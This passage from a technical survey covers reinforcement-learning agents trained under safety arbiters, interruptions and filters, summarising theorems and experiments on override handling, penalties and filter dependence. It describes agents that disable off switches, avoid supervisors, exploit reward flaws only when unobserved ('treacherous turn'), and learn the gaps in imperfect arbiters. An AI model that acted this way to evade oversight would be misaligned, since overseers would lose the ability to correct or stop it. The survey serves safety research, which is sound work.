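The proofs require interruptions to fail occasionally, because a learner can discover what an action is worth only if the machine sometimes carries it out. The probability that the button works may approach 1 over time, but only slowly. One schedule that satisfies the proof is 1 − c/log t after *t* steps, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but gives the learner fewer chances to see the results of its chosen actions.

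### When the machine carries out a different action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to a much wider class of overrides. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The paper's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the machine carries out action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π.

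Without an arbiter, P_A is the probability that the policy gives to *a*. Suppose a car's policy swerves with probability 0.5, brakes with 0.3 and slows gently with 0.2. If an arbiter masks the swerve, P_A is 0 for swerving, 0.6 for braking and 0.4 for slowing gently. P_A can also depend on the whole policy rather than on its choice in one state, which covers a supervisor who inspects the network or tests it in simulation before letting it act. Worn motors and physical damage also fit the definition, because they change what the machine does.

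In an ordinary decision process, several ways of defining the best policy give the same answer. Langlois and Everitt prove that these definitions can give different answers when something overrides the learner's actions.

*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy that collects the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different policies and move towards those that score well. The scores are based on what the machine actually did, including any overrides, so the method aims for the policy that works best with the arbiter in place.

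*Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning. The learner looks for a table that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward and E is the average over possible next states, and then chooses the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with any arbiter or none. The resulting policy acts as though the machine would carry out every action it chose.

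The *policy-value* objective, used by Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action under the current policy. With overrides, "the next action" has two meanings. *Virtual Sarsa* draws it from the policy and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring overrides. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the machine carried out, so it takes future overrides into account. But it chooses its present action as if that action could not be overridden, because Q(s, a) is the value of actually carrying out *a*.

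The equations for empirical Sarsa sometimes have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the override happens only if the policy chooses a particular action with probability 1. At any lower probability, that action looks best, so the policy should choose it every time. Once it does, the override makes the action look bad.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, and empirical Sarsa provably converges if its equations have a solution. The proofs require finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The machine must also carry out every action in every state infinitely often, which an arbiter can prevent.

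Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. This contradicts the simpler rule that earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues had suggested, in which on-policy learners adapt to overrides and *off-policy* learners do not. Sarsa, which is also on-policy, adapted in those experiments, but Q-learning, which is off-policy, did not.

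### Two incentives

Langlois and Everitt describe two ways a learner can gain by adapting to overrides. A learner has an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers policies that steer towards states where overrides constrain it less. Their examples are hiding from a supervisor and disabling an off switch. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it prefers policies that reduce the override at the current step, either by avoiding actions that trigger it or by making its network look acceptable to someone who inspects it.

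Some behaviour called "adversarial" is welcome. For example, a policy that stops proposing swerves because the arbiter always blocks them is responding to the policy incentive, which is what most designers want.

Langlois and Everitt use causal diagrams to find out which incentives each learner has. A learner can gain by responding to the arbiter only if the arbiter and the policy both influence the same reward. If their influences first meet at the present action, the learner has a policy incentive. If the policy influences the reward by changing the next state, the learner has a state incentive. Reward maximisation produces both incentives, empirical Sarsa produces only the state incentive, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produce neither.

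### Four learners under supervision

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on three small tasks. In the first, the learner chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real, but one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either case. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the learner earns −3.

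The other two tasks were simplified versions of grid puzzles by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the shortest path gives a small reward, but afterwards random actions replace the learner's choices 90% of the time.

| Learner | Real or simulated job | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
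|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw everywhere, gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, behaves well in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

In the task with the supervisor, each method's 100 training runs all produced the same policy. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa started with the intended behaviour only because of how the program broke ties, and then learned a policy that earned less reward. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, but needed far more training data. Langlois and Everitt compare its behaviour to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well during testing to gain more freedom later.

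One argument is that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the better choices here despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function has a flaw. This is a good argument if somebody looks at the failures and corrects the reward, but the failures do not help much if the machine is already in use and nobody is checking.

The same indifference is harmful when the override is damage. Q-learning leaves the off switch alone and drinks the whisky because it ignores the possibility that something may change its later actions. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing what the training program records. If the program records the action the learner chose instead of the random one that replaced it, Q-learning treats the whisky's effects as part of how the world works and learns to avoid them.

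Another test included REINFORCE, a basic *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly to make well-rewarded choices more likely. The learner chose among rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the reward of 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to give most of its probability to the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better options and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour for future work, and Orseau and Armstrong had already left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. This gap matters because many robot policies come from policy-gradient methods.

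### Learning under a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter that prevents every failure need not make a policy worse at its task, provided the filter is perfect. Designers mark certain states as failures, and a policy counts as safe only if its probability of ever reaching one is zero. Let Ω* be the largest safe set and φ a perfect filter for it, which changes only the actions that could take the system out of Ω*.

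They then treat the filter as part of the policy's surroundings. In this *filtered process*, proposing action *a* in state *s* has the effect of carrying out φ(s, a) and earns r(s, φ(s, a)). The policy needs no information about the filter. Their theorem has three parts:

1. The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this type also converges on the filtered process.
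3. If a policy's expected reward in the filtered process is within ε of the maximum, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The first part follows by the same induction as the earlier safety proofs. The second part holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with slightly different rewards and transitions, so existing convergence proofs apply to it unchanged.

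For the third part, consider a delivery robot that earns 4 for taking a permitted route, 2 for waiting, and 10 for a forbidden shortcut. A perfect filter replaces the shortcut with waiting. In the filtered process, the three proposals earn 4, 2 and 2, so the maximum is 4. The best safe action also earns 4. The two maxima always agree, because the filter can output every safe action and nothing else. Oh and colleagues apply this argument to the Bellman equation:

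max over all *a* of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe *a* of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state, and on the left side that state depends on the filtered action. Both problems therefore have the same equation for the best possible value, and with a discount factor below 1 that equation has only one solution. A policy whose actions pass through the filter carries out the same actions in both problems, so it earns the same reward in each.

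The theorem needs all of the following:

- Every training episode starts in Ω*, which must contain at least one state and include its own boundary.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, the rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- The states, actions, rewards, transitions, filter and policies meet some technical conditions that make the averages well defined.
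- The learning algorithm's own requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold in the filtered process.
- The same filter stays on after training.

These assumptions exclude many arbiters in use. Some arbiters change over time. The adaptive Simplex design of Maderbacher and colleagues, for instance, extends its safe region as the machine runs. Others are imperfect because they block some safe actions, and a policy trained under such a filter can at best become the best policy the filter allows. If a car's only fallback is braking, for example, its policy will never learn a late swerve that the arbiter always blocks.

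Oh and colleagues used two approximations in simulation. One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether an action was safe, and reduced violations without eliminating them. The other simulated each proposed action followed by 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the trained policies scored at least as well as policies trained without a filter. These results support the theorem, though both tasks were simple and stopping was always safe in them.

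Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) reuse the theorem for a humanoid robot in *FAITH*. They note that it does not guarantee the safety of the controller they deploy, because their learned filter only approximates a perfect one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) extends the theory to games between robots, where each policy learns to "cooperate with the filter".

### Why Q-learning both ignores and obeys the filter

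The two sets of results seem to conflict. According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning ignores overrides and converges to the policy that would be best without them, but Oh and colleagues list Q-learning among the algorithms that converge to the best safe policy under a filter.

The difference arises because Langlois and Everitt assume that the training program records the action the machine carried out, while Oh and colleagues assume that it records the action the policy proposed. Suppose the delivery robot's arbiter catches the shortcut 99 times in 100 and makes the robot wait instead. If the program records the executed action, the table entry for the shortcut changes only when the robot takes it, so the entry settles at 10, while the entry for the permitted route settles at 4. The robot therefore proposes the shortcut every time and earns an average of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08. If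 the program records the proposed action, the entry for the shortcut settles at 2.08, so the robot takes the permitted route.

With a perfect filter, the robot never takes the shortcut, so a program that records executed actions leaves the shortcut's entry at its initial value. If that value is 0, the robot takes the permitted route, but if it is 12, the robot proposes the shortcut forever and has to wait each time. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof does not cover this case because it requires the machine to carry out every action infinitely often.

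So the two theorems don't contradict each other, and designers can choose whether the learner records the executed actions or its own proposals. If it records executed actions, it has no incentive to avoid the arbiter, but it can keep proposing actions the arbiter rejects. Recording proposals instead makes it adapt to the arbiter, which is desirable only if the arbiter is good.

Even under a perfect filter, a policy that records its proposals may become dependent on the filter. For the machine with the 10 m limit, the filter turned proposals of 3 and 5 into 2. If 2 is the best safe velocity, proposing 2, 3 or 5 is equally good in the filtered process, so a policy that proposes 5 satisfies the theorem. But that policy will break the limit if someone switches the filter off. Experiments have measured such dependence in trained policies.

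### What an imperfect arbiter rewards

Under a perfect filter, exploitation cannot lead to an unsafe state. A policy also can't gain anything by provoking interventions, because each replacement is a safe action that it could have chosen itself. It can gain if an intervention brings something it can't get any other way. For example, if the robot earned a reward of 5 whenever a person caught it on the shortcut and carried it to its destination, it would do best to get caught every time. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility is meant to rule out seeking interruptions as well as avoiding them.

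If the arbiter sometimes misses a forbidden action, a learner that maximises its real reward will weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught. With a detection rate of *p*, the shortcut earns

10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

on average, compared with 4 for the permitted route. The shortcut pays better whenever *p* is below 75%. At a detection rate of 50%, it earns 6. An arbiter that catches half of all violations may look like a useful safety measure, but here it leaves the robot with a good reason to keep trying.

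Designers can subtract a penalty *k* for each intervention. At a detection rate of 50%, the shortcut then earns 6 − 0.5*k*, so *k* must exceed 4 to make the shortcut worse than the alternative and deter the robot. In general, at a detection rate *p*, the penalty must exceed 6/*p* − 8, which is 52 if the arbiter catches 10% of attempts and 592 if it catches 1%. If the arbiter never catches the shortcut, no penalty can deter the robot because the robot never incurs it.

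Large penalties can make the robot stop moving altogether when the arbiter also raises false alarms. Suppose the arbiter catches 10% of shortcuts and wrongly stops the robot on 5% of its trips along the permitted route, making it wait each time. With a penalty of k, the shortcut earns 9.2 − 0.1k on average, the permitted route earns 3.9 − 0.05k, and waiting always earns 2. The shortcut is the best option for penalties up to 72, and above that waiting is best. No penalty makes the permitted route the best option, so the designers would have to improve the detector.

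The training program also has to record the penalty in the shortcut's entry in the table. If it records the penalty against waiting, the action that was executed, the entry for waiting falls and the shortcut's entry stays at 10.

An arbiter's average detection rate can be a poor guide to what a trained policy will do. Suppose there are 100 forbidden actions, each of which earns a reward of 10 if it gets through, and the arbiter always catches 99 of them and always misses the other. Its detection rate is 99% on forbidden actions chosen at random. But a policy that learns from its rewards will settle on the action that the arbiter misses, where the detection rate is zero. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues with the game *Road Runner*, a policy learned to get past a filter that was itself a trained network.

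Detection rates may also vary by location. If the arbiter catches 90% of shortcuts in one building and 50% in another, the shortcut earns 2.8 in the first building and 6 in the second. A robot that can choose where to work will prefer the second, which is an example of the state incentive. If the robot originally divided its time equally between the buildings, the arbiter would have caught 70% of attempts. Once training has moved the robot to the second building, the arbiter catches only 50%, although the arbiter itself has not changed.

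### When different proposals get the same correction

The theorem of Oh and colleagues describes the result of learning if it converges, but projection can make that result hard to reach. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study what they call *action aliasing*, which occurs when a filter corrects several unsafe proposals to the same safe action.

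Suppose a machine's action u may not exceed 1, and its reward is −(u − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5. Without a filter, an action of 1.1 would earn −0.36 and an action of 5 would earn −20.25, so the learner could see that 5 is much worse. With a filter that enforces the limit, both proposals become 1 and earn −0.25. The learner cannot tell from these rewards that 1.1 is closer to a good action than 5 is, or even that it should propose something smaller.

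The problem matters most for *actor-critic* methods, which train two networks. The critic estimates the future reward from each action, and training adjusts the policy (the actor) in the direction that raises this estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for every proposal above 1, so there is no such direction. If an action has several components, the learner loses only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary. It can still learn to move along the boundary, except at a corner, where it may lose the signal in several directions at once.

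Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, which is the one in the theorem of Oh and colleagues, the critic learns the value of proposals and has to learn the filter's effect from data. In the second, the critic learns only the value of corrected actions. In the example, this critic would learn that an action slightly below 1 is better than 1. But to update the policy, the training program has to multiply the slope of the critic's value estimate by the rate at which the corrected action changes with the proposal. That rate is zero for any proposal above 1, so the policy again receives no signal.

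Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. Training is also identical for some algorithms, such as A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution and uses a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions. The position matters for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. When the filter is in the environment, the critic always has some error, which often leaves a slope for the policy to follow. When the filter is in the policy, the slope is multiplied by exactly zero.

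When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, if the filter corrects proposals of 5 and 1.1 to 1, the penalties are 16 and 0.01, so the policy learns to move towards 1. Under a perfect filter, this need not lower the best achievable reward, because the best safe policy can propose its safe actions directly and never be penalized. The penalty also removes the policy's reason to depend on the filter, since proposing 5 is now worse than proposing the safe action. In practice, a policy that adds random variation to its actions will sometimes overshoot and be penalized when it works near the boundary.

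When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the signal, because the penalty's gradient is also multiplied by zero. One remedy is to add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This *per-sample loss* pulls proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set, and it ignores later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the original proposal and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

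They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering round obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average total reward with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result from four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
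|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy gave clearly worse results than the other placement on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other placement. Performance varied widely between runs, and choosing the best of four weights inflates the results for all the remedies, so small differences in the table mean little. The large drop from the first column to the third fits the theory well.

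The drone tests show how much a policy can come to rely on corrections. When the environment included the filter but no penalty, the filter intervened an average of 194 times per test. The largest penalty reduced this to 46 and improved the reward.

However, penalizing interventions can lower the reward and even make interventions more frequent. On the pendulum task, the largest penalty eliminated interventions but lowered the average reward from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, A2C without a penalty averaged 57 interventions and a reward of −19.5. With a penalty weight of 1, interventions rose to 100 and the reward fell to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety.

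Putting the filter in the policy also made training about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower, because the program must calculate how each correction depends on the proposal. The slowdown was smallest on the obstacle task, which had the simplest projection problem. Markgraf and colleagues recommend the filter in the environment as a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find, and the filter in the policy where the improvement is worth the extra computation.

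## Experiments on training with a fixed arbiter

Researchers can test whether a policy depends on its arbiter by training it with the arbiter on, then testing it with the arbiter on and off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this with 880 policies in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They distrusted many published comparisons of safe training methods. When they tried to replicate some of them from the original code, almost all the reported advantages disappeared once the ordinary learner had the same starting conditions and amount of tuning.

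### 880 policies, with the arbiter on and off

The policies learned in simulation to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft. The docking spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit falls as it gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The docking task has two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions.

For docking, the team used four arbiters that enforce the speed limit, two based on switching and two on projection. In each pair, one arbiter uses a safe set defined in advance, and the other predicts what would happen if the fallback took over. For the pendulum task, the team used only the predictive switching arbiter.

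The team compared two learning algorithms. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is on-policy and learns only from recent actions of the current policy. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC) is off-policy and also learns from stored older experience. Some policies trained without an arbiter, and some of these received a penalty for breaking a constraint. The others trained with an arbiter, and the program either ignored its interventions, subtracted a small penalty for each one, or recorded the corrected action as if the policy had chosen it.

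For each combination, the team trained ten policies from different *random seeds*, which determine things like a network's initial weights and the actions it tries. They then tested each policy 100 times with the arbiter on and 100 times with it off.

Policies trained with PPO and the predictive switching arbiter, without a penalty for interventions, docked in 92% of the two-dimensional tests with the arbiter on and 34% with it off. For policies trained with the penalty, switching the arbiter off reduced success from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised policies docked in 89% of tests with the arbiter on and 92% with it off. On the pendulum task, both kinds of PPO policy succeeded every time, with or without the arbiter.

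The table shows how often PPO policies docked in two dimensions, first with the arbiter on and then with it off.

| Arbiter | Trained without arbiter or penalty | Trained with arbiter, no penalty | Trained with arbiter and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, safe set defined in advance | 60% → 47% | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Switching, predictive | 73% → 27% | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| Projection, safe set defined in advance | 61% → 37% | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
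| Projection, predictive | 49% → 20% | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

The largest drops came from projection without a penalty. In that setup, training does little to teach the policy to slow down, because the arbiter slows the spacecraft for it.

But policies that had never trained with an arbiter also did much better with one, as the first column shows. With predictive switching, their success rate fell by 47 percentage points when the team turned the arbiter off, compared with 58 points for the policies that had trained with it. The arbiter helps any policy that approaches too fast, so training with it can't account for the whole drop.

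A policy can also depend on the arbiter for safety even if it docks successfully without it. When the arbiter was turned off, the success rate of the policies trained with the first arbiter in the table and no penalty fell only from 85% to 83%, but they broke a constraint in an average of 155 of the 230 steps in each test. The penalised policies broke one about once per test.

### Seeds and rankings

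Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes learn to depend on an arbiter. Even among ten policies trained in the same setup and differing only in their random seeds, some became dependent and others did not. An average docking rate of 34% might come from ten policies that each dock a third of the time, or from three or four that nearly always dock and six or seven that nearly always fail. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular policy depends on its arbiter therefore has to test that policy.

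Chance also affects the comparisons between setups. The policies in the first column of the table were trained without the arbiter, yet their success rate with the arbiter off ranged from 20% to 47% across four groups of ten policies. For policies trained without an arbiter but with a penalty for violations, the success rate ranged from 68% to 93%. The drop from 92% to 34% is more reliable than most comparisons in the study, because it compares the same policies under two conditions.

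Hamilton and colleagues rank training with a penalty for violations and no arbiter as the most effective setup. They judge each setup by how well its policies perform with the arbiter off, and this one was consistently among the best. Its policies broke a constraint only about once per docking test. This criterion suits an engineer who plans to remove the arbiter after training, but is less relevant to a machine that will always have one.

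Training with both an arbiter and a penalty came second, although with PPO it often did better than the top-ranked setup. With the first arbiter in the table, for example, policies trained this way docked in 89% of two-dimensional tests with the arbiter off, compared with 68% for the top-ranked setup. The top-ranked setup lets the policy break constraints while it learns, so the team recommends using both the arbiter and the penalty if training itself has to be safe.

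The study is less informative about SAC, because agents trained with it rarely docked in any setup. The docking task's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

Later work in the same line of spacecraft research supports the main finding. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reviews these experiments and links dependence to whether policies are penalized for interventions. Without a penalty, policies come to rely on the arbiter in riskier states. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used a harder task, in which the spacecraft must also control which way it points. Policies trained with and without an arbiter both completed the inspection. Those with the arbiter took about 200 seconds longer and used more fuel, but violated safety about 0.2% of the time, compared with just under 5% for those without.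 Each policy was tested under the same conditions it was trained in, so these results do not measure dependence.

### Three ways of handling an override

Hamilton and colleagues found that recording the corrected action, one of the three ways of handling an override in training, worked very badly with PPO. The resulting policies almost never succeeded at docking, even with the arbiter on. On the pendulum task, they lasted an average of 65 of 200 steps with the arbiter off. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, but the policy did not choose the corrected actions. SAC does not have this restriction, and its pendulum policies did equally well with corrected actions.

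Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods across three kinds of arbiter: masking, projection, and replacement of unsafe actions with random safe ones. They trained five algorithms with ten seeds each on a pendulum and on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. All three arbiters prevented every violation, while the policies without an arbiter still committed some even after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

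Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the program needed a backup.

Masking is simple for a short list of actions but awkward for continuous ones. The team's version rescales the full range of actions to fit the safe range. If the policy can command anything from −30 to 30 and only −10 to 10 is safe, a command of 15 becomes 5. This works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range. The rescaling did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the drone.

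For both replacement and projection, the penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Ignoring interventions was much worse with projection than with replacement. Markgraf and colleagues (2025) later proposed action aliasing as a possible explanation, because under aliasing the learner can't tell how bad a corrected proposal was. Recording the corrected action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because replacement changes the action more and so produces actions the policy was unlikely to choose.

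Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible, but warn that it could fail in other tasks if the policy finds an unintended way to avoid it. They measured reliance by how often the arbiter intervened. This is a useful indicator, but a low intervention rate does not show what happens when the arbiter misses one of the few interventions still needed.

An earlier experiment shows that learning from corrected actions can fail badly even with an off-policy algorithm. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) trained pendulum policies with an on-policy algorithm (TRPO) and an off-policy one (DDPG). In one version, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable action, and the policies learned from the replacement. After a million training steps, these policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, on average after about 15 of 500 steps.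 In the other version, the policies learned from their own unrecoverable actions, each with a large penalty, and never proposed one in the tests.

The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, though, because the second version also ended the training run after each unrecoverable action.

### How large the penalty has to be

The size of the penalty may explain why it worked in three dimensions and not in two, though Hamilton and colleagues left that question for future work. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while exceeding the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1 per step and docking added 1. In two dimensions, the penalised policies under predictive switching caused an average of 108 interventions per test, a total penalty of only about 0.11.

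In three dimensions, the unpenalised policies had an average return of −33 with the arbiter on. The penalty for interventions is far too small to explain this return by itself, so the spacecraft must have exceeded the speed limit despite the arbiter. The penalised policies would then have received the larger penalty for speeding during training, and they learned to cause almost no interventions. This is an inference from the averages, and nobody has tested it on the docking task.

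In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the penalty for corrections by the filter, using a small drone that has to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Their arbiter is a projection filter that searches for a safe plan over the next 20 time steps. During training, they multiplied the squared size of each correction by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. They also started each run from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan.

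They trained five PPO policies for each setting and tested them in simulation from 100 starting points. The table shows the average return, out of a maximum of 250 for perfect tracking.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
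| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy flew well with the filter and hardly at all without it. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, and less than 2% below that of the best setting. A large enough penalty therefore removed nearly all the measured dependence on the filter while barely lowering the return. However, the standard deviation at this weight rose from 14 with the filter to 50 without it, so some unfiltered flights went much worse.

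A policy can earn a good return and still fly the drone unsafely. The figure of eight extends slightly beyond the area in which the drone may fly, so a policy that follows it perfectly breaks the limits. Without the filter, policies from every setting broke the limits, though less often when trained with larger penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter, even after training with a penalty.

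The first two rows show the opposite problem. Policies trained without the filter lost 12 to 22 points when it was added, because they had learned to fly a drone that executed their commands unchanged. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), which used drones to stand in for spacecraft, reports a similar effect. The same policy flew with and without an arbiter. With the arbiter, which intervened often to enforce speed limits, the policy no longer inspected every point.

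In 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that training under a perfect filter need not reduce performance if the same filter stays on afterward. Two systems from 2026 follow this approach with learned filters. Zhang and colleagues leave safety out of the task reward altogether, and *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to keep the same filter after training.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, five times with each of several settings. The policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 264 out of a possible 375, and the best policy trained with the filter scored 316. A policy trained without the filter but penalized for violations scored 312. A penalty alone therefore gave most of the improvement on this task, as Hamilton and colleagues would have expected.

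The filter's main advantage was safer training. In the simulated task, policies trained without a filter or penalty broke a constraint in 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for those trained with the filter. Filtering made each step about five times slower to compute, but the policies needed fewer steps. With a penalty weight of 1, they needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than policies trained without the filter or a penalty.

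### Retraining after each takeover

Phan and colleagues' full design, *Neural Simplex*, continues training after the machine goes into use. In ordinary Simplex, a policy that makes a dangerous mistake will make it again in the same situation. Neural Simplex uses each takeover to correct the policy:

1. The learned policy proposes an unrecoverable action, and the fallback takes over.
2. While the fallback controls the machine, the policy continues to propose actions in "shadow mode", without carrying them out.
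3. A model simulates one step of what each proposal would have done. The program stores the result, with a large penalty if the proposal was unrecoverable.
4. A learning algorithm updates the policy from these stored results, together with its original training data.
5. The arbiter returns control when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a simulation shows that the updated policy would not trigger another takeover soon.

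The policy learns from its own proposals, not from the fallback's actions. Copying the fallback would be safe but would also teach the policy to be as slow or cautious as the fallback.

In the first case study, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback braked to a stop, turned in a random safe direction and drove on. The team ran the system 10,000 times, and the fallback took over in 456 runs, which led to about 71,000 policy updates.

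They then tested the original and retrained policies from the same 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever the policy proposed an unrecoverable action. Retraining reduced the number of runs that ended this way from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for another three million steps helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover got into.

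The second case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous and the device can't remove it, so the fallback can only turn off the pump. The team deliberately undertrained the policy. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In 1,000 separate tests, the original policy always reached an unrecoverable state, while the retrained one never did and had an average return 2.9 times as high.

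These are large improvements, but the policies had a lot of room to improve. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places, and the pancreas experiment started with an intentionally poor policy. Retraining also requires a model accurate enough to predict what each rejected action would have done. If the model is wrong, retraining treats some good actions as mistakes or overlooks real ones.

Hamilton and colleagues planned to include Neural Simplex in their comparison but left it for later. A 2025 design by Maderbacher and colleagues leaves the policy unchanged and instead extends the fallback and the region in which it can recover. Retraining the policy and extending the fallback both reduce takeovers, but only retraining makes the policy less dependent on them.

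### Training without the override

One experiment gives a more favourable view of training with an arbiter. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication and computing but may make the machine unstable. The arbiter predicts the next state. If the machine would tilt too far, for example, a fallback takes over and issues commands at the shortest allowed interval. Each override reduces the policy's reward by 100.

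Removing both the override and its penalty worsened results on all three main tasks. The average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone flying in a vertical plane. The cart and the drone also strayed further from their target positions, the drone about three times as far. Without the arbiter, the policies explored a much wider range of states and earned less reward per step.

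Haroon and colleagues removed the penalty along with the override, whereas the top-ranked setup in the earlier study by Hamilton and colleagues kept a penalty for violations. The two studies compared different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier ranking.

A closer comparison replaced the override with a penalty whose weight the training program kept adjusting. The best of these policies waited 21% to 52% less than those trained with the override, and on the drone task violations reached 35%. This suggests that the override itself helped. However, the comparison tested only one way of setting the penalty, and a well-chosen fixed penalty might have done better.

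The advantage mostly disappeared on a harder task, flying a drone in three dimensions. Policies trained with SAC waited about 0.3 seconds with or without the arbiter, although those without it tilted about twice as much. The adjustable penalty did about as well as the override and led to no violations.

The studies also disagree about algorithms. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that on-policy learning benefits more from an arbiter, but in the 2026 study the on-policy algorithm PPO failed on the pendulum. Its average wait was at most about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for the off-policy algorithm DQN. The team suggests that algorithms with a memory of past experience learn more easily from rare, large penalties. The docking task had small, frequent penalties and rewards chosen for PPO, so neither study supports a general rule.

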